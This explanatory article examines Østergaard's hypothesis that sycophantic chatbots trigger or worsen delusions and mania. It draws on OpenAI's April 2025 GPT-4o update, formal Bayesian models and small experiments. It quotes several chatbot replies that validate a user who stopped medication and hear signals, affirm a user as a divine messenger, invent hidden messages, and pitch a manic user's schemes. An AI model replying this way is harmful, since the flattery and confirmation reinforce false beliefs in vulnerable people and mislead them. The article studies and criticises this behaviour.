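# Søren Dinesen Østergaard on chatbot sycophancy and delusions

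## The 2023 warning and the mechanism it proposed

Søren Dinesen Østergaard is a Danish psychiatrist who argues that AI chatbots can trigger or worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He now thinks the main cause is the chatbots' tendency to agree with and praise users, whatever users say. When he first warned about this in August 2023, he had no cases to cite and gave a different explanation.

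Østergaard is a professor at Aarhus University's Department of Clinical Medicine and heads research at Aarhus University Hospital's Department of Affective Disorders, which deals with mood disorders such as depression and bipolar disorder. He studied delusions well before he wrote about chatbots. According to Psykiatriveka's short professional profile, *Søren Dinesen Østergaard*, he took his medical degree in 2009 and wrote his doctoral thesis on psychotic depression, in which a severely depressed patient also has delusions or hallucinations. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says he is "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but that his personal opinion is of little interest and researchers have to test the hypothesis.

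### Delusion, psychosis and sycophancy

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with fixed conviction despite evidence against it, and the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines it similarly. Nielsen and Osler (2026) warn in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that such definitions are only a rough guide, because they do not cleanly separate delusions from religious experience, superstition or conspiratorial thinking. Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Delusion*, adds to the definition that the person formed the belief on evidence that did not properly support it.

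Clinicians sort delusions by theme. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, count ten themes in the DSM-5, three of which matter for Østergaard's argument. A person with a persecutory delusion believes that others are spying on them or plotting against them. A person with a delusion of reference believes that an ordinary remark or event carries a message meant for them. A grandiose delusion concerns the person's own powers, importance or mission.

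In psychosis, a person loses contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations (perceptions that have no outside source, such as voices). Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* also lists disorganised thoughts as a symptom. Schizophrenia is the best-known psychotic disorder, but people with bipolar disorder, severe depression or Alzheimer's disease can also have delusions. AI engineers use "hallucination" in an unrelated sense, to mean a chatbot's production of false statements.

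Nielsen and Osler point out that the major diagnostic manuals usually leave the word "psychosis" undefined, and they object to treating psychosis as either present or absent. Østergaard's concern is largely with people between those two states. He told Aarhus University that he worries about people who are "developing a delusion" and need someone to guide them back to reality.

People are prone to psychosis if they have a raised risk of it, for example because of earlier illness or family history, but they are hard to identify. Østergaard's own group trained an algorithm on the health records of 24,449 Danish patients to predict who would develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. According to the news article *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), roughly 13 of every 100 patients the algorithm marked as high-risk later received one of the two diagnoses, compared with about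 five of every 100 it marked as low-risk. A warning addressed to people prone to psychosis will therefore reach many who never fall ill and miss some who do.

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next likely word. Rivals such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude do too. These chatbots write a new reply to fit each message from the user.

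Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) describe it in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* as excessive agreement or flattery that avoids confrontation. The word is borrowed from human flatterers, but here it describes a pattern in a program's output and does not imply that the program wants to please.

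### What Østergaard argued in 2023

After experimenting with ChatGPT, Østergaard had what he later called a "gut feeling" that such programs could be risky for people prone to delusions. He set out the concern in "Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?", a two-page editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*.

The editorial was an opinion piece and was not based on any patients. Dolan notes that nobody had yet verified a case. Østergaard has since described his concern as speculation at the time, and his later paper on the subject, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), is subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". His advice in 2023 was therefore modest. He urged clinicians to get to know the technology so that they would recognise symptoms that involved it.

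Østergaard gave two reasons for concern. The first was that the replies are so lifelike that a user easily gets the impression of "a real person at the other end", a phrase that the psychiatrist Joe Pierre quotes in Psychology Today's *Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?* (2025). Yet the user knows that no person is there. Psychologists call the strain of holding two contradictory things in mind *cognitive dissonance*, and people tend to look for a way to resolve it. Østergaard thought this strain might feed delusions in someone already prone to psychosis.

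When a chatbot seems like a person, most users remind themselves that they are typing to a machine. Someone close to psychosis might instead conclude that somebody is there, perhaps a spirit, a hidden operator or a machine that has become conscious. Such conclusions are extreme forms of anthropomorphism, which means treating a machine as if it had a human mind, feelings or intentions.

A later review of the psychiatric literature, *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, gives some support to this part of the argument. According to the review, a chatbot's fluent responses encourage people to see intention in a system that has none. The reviewers connect this with the aberrant salience model of psychosis, in which neutral events seem unusually significant to a person and a delusion develops to explain them.

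Østergaard's second reason is that the inner workings of generative AI "leave ample room for speculation [and] paranoia", in words quoted by Psychology Today. A user may fully accept that the correspondent is a computer program and still wonder how it can answer so well. Few users could explain how a language model produces a sentence, and a person without an explanation may adopt a sinister one.

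Østergaard illustrated the danger with statements he imagined patients making. In a persecutory example, the patient believes that a foreign intelligence agency is using the chatbot to spy on them. In a delusion of reference, the patient concludes from the wording of a series of answers that the chatbot is sending them a personal message, which the patient is "unfortunately not allowed to convey". In a grandiose example, the patient has been up all night corresponding with the chatbot and now has a hypothesis for carbon reduction that they believe will save the planet. They have just emailed it to Al Gore, the former US vice-president and climate campaigner.

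### What the explanation left out

The chatbot's hidden workings readily explain the spying example, since the user cannot see who or what is behind the screen and imagines an intelligence agency there. The lifelike exchange explains the secret message. Both delusions are about the chatbot itself, so these explanations are limited in scope.

Nielsen and Osler make the point with a distinction that the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers drew between the form of an experience and its content. A person can remember, imagine or hallucinate the same white mouse. The mouse is the content, and remembering, imagining or hallucinating is the form. In the same way, a patient with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may be convinced that the neighbours are spying. A doctor can infer little about which illness the patient has from the fact that the delusion is about neighbours,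 and could infer no more if it were about a chatbot.

People with psychosis have also been working new technology into their delusions for over a century. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) mention radio, television, computer chips and satellites. They cite an older explanation that people may use the technology of the day to account for experiences they cannot understand. The largest recent group in the review of technology-themed delusions included 228 patients with psychosis. Of these, 201 had delusional thoughts, and 104 of those 201 described delusions with a technological theme.

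At that rate, chatbots were bound to turn up in delusions whether or not they caused any. A patient who thinks ChatGPT is spying on him might otherwise have thought his phone was. Even if a clinician saw patients exactly like the first two Østergaard imagined, a sceptic could still say that they would have become ill anyway and that only the subject of their delusions was new.

Of Østergaard's two reasons, the lifelike exchange is stronger than the hidden workings. Most listeners could not have explained how a radio works either, but a radio announcer does not reply to them. A patient who believes that a newsreader is addressing him has to disregard the fact that the newsreader is addressing everyone. A chatbot generates its answer for one user, in response to what he has just typed, so a delusion of reference can start from something true.

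But neither reason explains much about why a belief would grow during a conversation. The user notices within minutes that the chatbot seems like a person despite being a machine, and one might expect that dissonance to fade with familiarity. The chatbot's workings are as obscure on the first day as on the hundredth. Most importantly, neither reason depends on what the chatbot tells the user. If dissonance and mystery were the full explanation, a chatbot that always contradicted a user's odd ideas would be about as dangerous as one that endorsed them, since it would be just as lifelike and just as obscure.

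*Speaking to no one*, a 2026 paper, proposes that chatbot users face an "ontological dissonance" between the appearance of a continuing relationship and the absence of anyone to have it with. Most users manage this conflict without trouble. For someone isolated or distressed, though, leaving the conversation feels like breaking off a relationship, while staying means no longer asking what is on the other side. Such a person may come to believe that the partner exists but is constrained or suppressed. This theory is close to Østergaard's first reason, but it adds an explanation of how the strain leads to belief. It also involves the fit between the chatbot's output and the user's expectations and emotional tone, which is closely related to sycophancy.

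Of the three examples, only the Al Gore one involves a delusion that is not about the chatbot. Over a night of correspondence with it, the patient came to believe something about his own plan and his own importance. Augustin and colleagues distinguish delusions about technology from delusions that a person builds through sustained interaction with it, and they propose a shift from the first to the second as a working hypothesis. The Al Gore patient fits the second description. For him to still believe in his plan by morning, the chatbot must at least have failed to raise the objections a friend would have raised, which is close to the idea that Østergaard adopted later.

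He could have written the example without that idea, however. A sleepless night and a scheme to save the world are familiar signs of mania, a period of abnormally elated or irritable mood and high energy, sometimes with delusions. People with mania were writing to politicians long before chatbots existed, and the person in the example might have used the chatbot for little more than writing down ideas.

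According to Dolan, Østergaard also argued in the 2023 editorial that the dissonance could ignite psychosis "especially when the bot obligingly confirms far‑fetched ideas". Other accounts of the editorial do not support this. Pierre quotes sentences about the lifelike exchange and the chatbots' hidden workings. Augustin and colleagues name the same two grounds, realism and technical complexity, and do not mention chatbots agreeing with users. Østergaard cites his 2025 editorial for the chatbots' tendency to confirm and flatter, and the 2023 one only for the general concern. Dolan was summarising both editorials in August 2025 and may have conflated them.

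Østergaard predicted in 2023 that people would develop delusions around chatbots, and reports of such people then appeared. He singled out chatbots' tendency to agree with users as the likely cause only in 2025, after seeing many of those reports and after OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model for being too sycophantic. The early reports bear out his 2023 warning, but they don't confirm a prediction about the cause, because he proposed it after reading them.

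## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and what Østergaard drew from it

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and had updated several times, was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. An update that reached all users on 25 April made the model so flattering that OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technology officials collected examples from users. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. It replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

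### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of the cause. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the highly rated ones. The rating combines several reward signals, which may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves.

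For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

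OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measured, or how much each change contributed. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, similarly attributes the problem to the company giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In all three accounts, the weight given to users' approval was a large part of the problem, and none suggests that anyone at OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose.

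### Why testing missed it

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

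The update passed OpenAI's tests of its skill at mathematics, coding and conversation. It also passed safety tests, which dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version liked it and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back to it daily.

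That comparison could hardly have exposed the fault, because a model that has learned to win approval too well will score high on a test that measures approval.

According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. The accounts conflict on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI released the update because the user data looked good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

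### What Østergaard made of it

Østergaard's editorial appeared in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, he described a dramatic increase in reports of chatbot-related delusions since April and treated the update as a turning point. He drew on OpenAI's admission that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI had added that such behaviour could raise mental health concerns.

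This admission was more useful to a psychiatrist than one about flattery alone. A person developing a persecutory delusion may have little interest in compliments. They bring suspicion and anger to a conversation, and OpenAI conceded that its model had reinforced both.

Østergaard also had his own evidence. Monthly views of his 2023 editorial had risen from about 100 to over 1,300, and affected users and their families had sent him many emails. He now proposed that people may perceive chatbots as "belief-confirmers" that reinforce false beliefs when no other person corrects them.

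The 2025 hypothesis is much easier to test than the one he published in 2023. His earlier reasons were that chatbots are lifelike and opaque, but every modern chatbot is both, so researchers had little to compare. Sycophancy differs between versions of the same product, and engineers can raise or lower it by changing the reward signals. If it causes delusions, a more sycophantic version should cause more of them than an otherwise similar one. Dolan reports that Østergaard therefore asked for experiments that vary a chatbot's tendency to agree.

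He also applied this explanation to chatbots in general. "AI chatbots are optimized based on user feedback," he told Aarhus University, and he attributes their sycophancy to this. The April episode only partly supports his view, since it shows that user feedback can make a chatbot sycophantic, but according to OpenAI, other reward signals can counteract the effect.

### The argument from timing

The update has a weakness as evidence that sycophancy causes delusions, because it was live for only about four days. The people Østergaard worries about became deluded after what Aarhus University calls "prolonged and intensive use". *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), a case report he co-authored, describes a Danish man who became manic and deluded over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. The man's delusions concerned the US tariffs imposed in April 2025, so he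 may well have been using ChatGPT when the update was live. Even if he was, the update would have been live for only about four of those 56 or so days.

Four days could still have harmed someone who was already close to psychosis. OpenAI counted about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, and some of them must have been in that state. A sycophantic model can also endorse a grandiose idea quickly. Georgetown Law's brief quotes a user who reported that, after an hour of conversation, GPT-4o began insisting that the user was a divine messenger. But this user seems to have been complaining about the chatbot, and a chatbot's assertion doesn't mean that a person is firmly convinced of it. The update might explain a sudden worsening in late April, but not delusions that grew over months.

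The rise in page views is weak evidence that the update caused delusions. Dolan dates the rise to between May and June 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, and notes that news coverage spiked at the same time. Readers who had just seen a newspaper story about ChatGPT and delusions might well have looked up the psychiatrist who had predicted them, which would have raised page views whether or not more people were falling ill.

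The emails are better evidence because they describe particular people. But press coverage prompts people to write, and someone who reads about chatbot delusions may reinterpret a relative's earlier breakdown. Aarhus University says that Østergaard has been receiving such inquiries since 2023, so they did not begin with the update either.

OpenAI had its own warnings before April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

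The rollback did not end the problem. OpenAI described the restored version, an update from late March, as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it was also sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It adjusted the restored version's system prompt, but later said that such adjustments have a more limited effect than further training.

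If that is right, the period that matters is much longer than four days. A sycophantic GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from late March until August 2025, except for the few days when an even more sycophantic version replaced it. Four months is plenty of time for the slow process Østergaard describes. This makes his hypothesis more plausible, but it also means 25 April was not much of a turning point. That weekend, the flattery became too blatant for ordinary users to miss, and OpenAI then explained publicly where it had come from.

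### What became of GPT-4o

August 2025 is a better comparison because the change was large and it lasted. That month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained specifically to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The same technique had gone wrong in April and made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

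The system card also contains sycophancy results, which OpenAI had promised in May to start collecting before releases. On a fixed set of messages that might draw out a sycophantic reply, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

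A week before those figures appeared, Georgetown Law had complained in its brief that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI's fixes worked. Independent researchers have since found a change in the same direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in long conversations, ChatGPT was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that companies' policy choices influence this behaviour, but found that even updated models still behaved badly to a substantial degree.

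If sycophancy is a main cause of delusions, fewer ChatGPT users should have developed them after August 2025. That autumn, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at about 560,000 people. The figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, so we can't infer anything about the cause from it alone. Comparing it with a matching estimate for spring 2025 would be far more informative.

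Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). Outside developers could still use it in their own products, at least at first. OpenAI also said that users' affection for GPT-4o's warmth had shaped its successors, which let people choose a friendlier or more enthusiastic style.

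OpenAI's testing has moved closer to Østergaard's concern. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. It now tests models in simulated conversations in which a program plays a difficult user and reacts to each reply. In March 2026 OpenAI gave three successive models scores of 0.832, 1.000 and 0.985 on the mental health part of these tests, where higher is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a further improvement over the preceding model on mental health and emotional reliance. These tests count how often a model breaks OpenAI's safety policies, which is not quite the same as how readily it agrees with a user.

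### Psychological safety tests

Østergaard wants governments to pass laws requiring chatbots to pass thorough "psychological safety tests" before they go on the market. Companies currently decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough, which he calls "simply too risky" in Aarhus University's *New research*, from 2026. He compares the situation with that of social media, which spread around the world 20 years ago and which countries have only just begun to regulate for its effects on mental health, especially that of children and young people. He fears that the same thing is happening with chatbots.

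The April episode is good evidence for his argument about the companies. Some people at OpenAI noticed the problem, but the company overruled them because users liked the product. The commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by five per cent by the end of the year.

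Deciding what a test should contain is harder. Martin Monperrus and his colleague Stenqvist, who have designed tests of this kind, told Psychiatric Times (2026) that harm often emerges gradually, as a chatbot that responds well at first becomes more accommodating when the user pushes back. They want to see what happens over 20, 50 or 100 exchanges, which they said AI companies' safety teams do not check. OpenAI's simulated conversations are at least a step towards this. Researchers also usually run automated tests through the connection that software developers use, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that the same models behaved very differently in the public chat window. A regulator who tested only the developer connection could approve a model without seeing how it behaves with the public.

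OpenAI's account of the April update also suggests an objection to relying on tests before release. The company argues that no set of evaluations will catch everything and that subtle changes in tone often show up only in real use. This is a fair point about a model that had passed every formal test it was given. But none of those tests was for sycophancy, so the episode can't show that a proper sycophancy test would have missed the problem. A second objection concerns freedom, as OpenAI says it wants to treat "adults like adults" and give them more choice over how ChatGPT behaves, within safeguards. But someone who is becoming deluded may choose the chatbot that agrees with them.

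A rule would also need to cover updates. OpenAI considered the April 2025 update too subtle to announce in advance, and a law that applied only to new models would not have covered it. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed annual safety tests for large chatbot services, according to the encyclopedia article *Chatbot psychosis*. A yearly test could easily miss a version that is live for four days.

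## How agreement could turn an odd idea into a delusion

Østergaard thinks a delusion can develop through many small agreements. Someone prone to psychosis tells a chatbot a thought that is slightly unusual, improbable or false, and the chatbot supports it. The person returns with a stronger version, the chatbot supports that too, and over many rounds the person's thinking moves further and further from reality.

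Suppose a man sees the same grey car outside his house on two mornings and asks ChatGPT whether that is odd. It replies that he is right to trust his instincts. The next day he writes that the car is watching him, and the day after that he asks who sent it. He treats each answer as settled when he asks the next question, so an odd idea can become a delusion without any single reply being outrageous.

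Østergaard attaches two conditions to this. The first is isolation. He calls a chatbot a "belief-confirmer" only when no other person corrects the user's belief. If the man mentioned the car to his sister, she might tell him that a neighbour had bought it.

The second condition is misplaced trust. According to The Decoder, Østergaard suggests that people prone to delusions may anthropomorphise a chatbot because of its humanlike manner and so rely too much on its answers. In 2023 he had treated that manner as a source of mental strain, but here he uses it to explain why a user would believe the chatbot.

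The evidence for the second condition is limited. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) found little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier to persuade. They cite one study, based on general knowledge questions, in which people's beliefs shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. If that holds for delusions, a chatbot with a cold, expert manner might be no safer than a friendly one.

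Dohnány and colleagues call the loop "bidirectional belief amplification" and compare it to *folie à deux*, in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. To test the idea, they had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a user, whose level of paranoia they varied, and another play the chatbot. Across 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is evidence about how chatbots respond to paranoid messages, but it can't show how a real patient would react, because a program played the user.

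### What an agreeing reply is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to calculate how far a reply should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the belief is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

The man with the grey car starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that someone is following him. He assumes that ChatGPT would agree with him 90 per cent of the time if he were right and 45 per cent of the time if he were wrong, so each agreeing reply doubles the odds. His belief rises to about 2 per cent after one such reply, 14 per cent after four, 56 per cent after seven and 91 per cent after ten.

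If ChatGPT instead agrees 90 per cent of the time whether or not anyone is following him, its replies carry no information. Each one multiplies the odds by one, so after ten of them he should still think there is a 1 per cent chance that he is being followed. His arithmetic in the first case was correct, but he wrongly assumed that the chatbot would be less likely to agree with a false idea.

The same figures show why isolation matters. By his assumptions, a disagreeing reply is five and a half times as likely if he is wrong as if he is right, so one disagreement would cancel more than two agreements. If he had a sceptical sister and trusted her as much as the chatbot, she could offset its influence by disagreeing less than half as often as it agreed.

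Some people may also give each reply more weight. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, perhaps because they give new information too much weight relative to their existing beliefs. If the man treated each agreement as four times as likely if he were right as if he were wrong, five such replies would raise his confidence to 91 per cent. According to Dolan, Østergaard drew a comparison in 2025 with Bayesian accounts of psychosis, in which people give too much weight to confirming evidence and too little to other evidence.

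The example favours the theory by counting ten replies as ten separate pieces of evidence, even though they all come from the same chatbot. The calculation can also explain how the man's confidence rises, but not why it would become fixed, as it does in a delusion. At 91 per cent, two disagreeing replies would bring him back down to about 25 per cent, whereas someone with a delusion holds on to it despite such evidence.

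### Two formal models

Two other research groups published mathematical versions of this argument in February 2026. Their models describe people in general, not just those prone to psychosis.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who wants to know whether something is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts out undecided, at 50 per cent. In each round she says either that they are safe or that they aren't, at random in proportion to how strongly she believes each. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she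 has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.

The user applies Bayes' rule perfectly but wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial. Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once she has seen 12 more reports supporting it than opposing it. The researchers count this as a catastrophic spiral.

They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, almost no users spiralled. Significantly more did when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half did when every reply was. Replies that are always sycophantic contain no information about the world, so the user ends up convinced of whichever opinion she happened to voice first. A chatbot that invented evidence at random misled fewer users than one that invented it to please them, because random errors do not build on the user's opinions.

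Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from making anything up, which helped, but a sycophantic chatbot could still mislead the user by choosing which true facts to mention. The second was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how often it was. This helped much more, cutting the rate of catastrophic spirals to around 1.5 per cent or less. A warned user did best against a chatbot that flattered her most of the time, because she soon noticed and stopped trusting it. With both remedies combined, the truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that made things up, probably because made-up claims are easier to detect than selectively chosen facts.

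So an ideal reasoner can spiral for two reasons. If she hasn't been warned about sycophancy, she reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. A warning corrects that assumption, but she is still right to give the replies some weight, because a partly sycophantic chatbot does provide some real information. Occasionally, an unlucky run of replies then misleads her. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can win more convictions even when the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

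The second reason is much less important than the paper's title suggests. Probability theory implies that a reasoner who starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of her source will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues rightly reply that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots, but nearly all of the spiralling in their simulations comes from users who do not know that the chatbot is trying to please them.

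The starting point also matters, because Østergaard's user begins with an idea he himself finds improbable. In this model, someone who gave an idea a 1 per cent chance would voice it about once in 100 rounds and the sensible view in the rest, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly confirm the sensible view. For the loop to run as Østergaard describes, the user has to keep raising the idea far more often than his low confidence in it would predict. People who are preoccupied or frightened do this, but then the preoccupation comes first and the chatbot acts on it.

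Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion by proof. In their model, a user has several possible explanations for something, picks one with a probability proportional to how likely it seems, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot replies with examples from the real world, and over time the user converges on the truth. A sycophantic one replies with examples of what the world would look like if the user were right. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, this reply leaves the probability of each explanation unchanged, so the group learns nothing. But an individual who keeps receiving examples that fit one explanation becomes steadily more confident in it.

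They tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "numbers going up by two". Over three rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave participants more sequences that followed the true rule, and participants stated their best guess and how confident they were in it.

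Of the participants who received randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale as the numbers contradicted their guesses. With the default GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent found the rule and confidence rose by about five points. These results were statistically equivalent to those from a version instructed to choose sequences that fitted each participant's guess, where 8.4 per cent found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points.

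This experiment on real people shows ordinary chatbot behaviour making them more confident while they remained wrong. The effect is still far from a delusion. The typical participant spent about five minutes on an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the results may differ for beliefs people care about. A five-point rise in confidence about a number rule is also well within the range of normal error.

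### The extension to mania

Later in 2025, Østergaard proposed that chatbots might also bring on or prolong mania through a related mechanism. He thinks the main problem is emotion contagion, in which one person catches another's mood. A chatbot can intensify a user's elation by mirroring it, even though it has no mood of its own to pass on.

Østergaard suggested four ways a chatbot could contribute to mania. It may boost the user's elated mood and self-esteem. It may keep pace with racing thoughts and rapid talk, since it answers at once and prompts the user to continue. It may encourage the heightened sexual interest that often comes with mania. And because it can keep replying indefinitely, it may keep the user awake, and Østergaard counts lost sleep among the things that could drive mania.

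To try this out, he opened a new account on the free version of ChatGPT and posed as someone who was at least hypomanic (mildly manic). By its third reply, ChatGPT was praising how well he balanced work and family. It followed his jumps from subject to subject and urged him to share his first big idea. When he said he was flirting with a waitress during a family dinner, it drafted a text for him to send her. It also named and pitched his imaginary company, which would sell a cryptocurrency whose value followed the positions of the planets.

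Østergaard admitted that this was a single conversation, that he had set out to prove a point, and that he may have steered the chatbot. He still thought that people with bipolar disorder would more likely than not get replies in the same tone. The test shows that ChatGPT could produce such replies, but he did not compare them with replies to a calmer user or from a different chatbot. Because he was not manic, the test also could not show how such replies affect someone who is.

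At the end, Østergaard told ChatGPT what he had been doing and asked whether it could see the problem. It agreed at length, listed the risks, and complimented him on exposing them. He noticed the flattery but also wondered whether a chatbot could check for such problems in the background and adjust its tone without being asked. That is a reasonable idea for engineers to test, but this reply is poor evidence that it would work, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user suggests would also agree that there was a problem.

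The four routes depend on sycophancy to different degrees. Praise for a grandiose plan is clearly sycophantic, but a chatbot that criticised every idea could still keep someone up all night arguing with it, because it replies instantly at any hour. If Østergaard is right about mania, making chatbots less sycophantic would remove only part of the danger. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) also suggest that validating a patient and mirroring his mood both strengthened his delusions, although drugs had played a part in his illness.

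### Is sycophancy one thing?

Augustin and colleagues object that writers on this subject use "sycophancy" for several different things: validating a belief, elaborating on it, being effusive, and mirroring the user's emotions. They describe a man who asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT complimented him with "Great eye", but the rest of its reply was elaboration. It gave him four new things to believe by claiming to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

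Elaboration could do more damage than agreement alone. In Østergaard's loop, the user returns with a stronger version of the idea, but here the chatbot supplied it. A specific finding may also seem like much better evidence than a simple yes. An AI company could train a chatbot to stop flattering users openly without stopping it from elaborating on their ideas. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, 11.8 per cent of people found the rule with a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make them feel clever, slightly more than with ordinary GPT-5.1. With about 100 people in each group, the difference could be chance, but it is no evidence that open flattery was what held people back.

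This makes Østergaard's proposed experiments harder to design, but it does not refute him, because he blames chatbots for confirming users' beliefs as well as for flattering them. Researchers who vary a chatbot's "tendency to agree" have to decide which of these behaviours to change, and a negative result for one would not rule out an effect from the others.

A related objection is that feeling understood may itself matter. Augustin and colleagues suggest that people who feel understood and validated can come to treat a chatbot as an authority, whatever it is validating. The man with the grey car might come to trust ChatGPT because it responded patiently to his fears, before it had agreed with any of them. In practice, making someone feel understood is hard to separate from agreeing with them. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training chatbots to be more empathetic also made them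 more likely to validate false beliefs and promote conspiracy theories.

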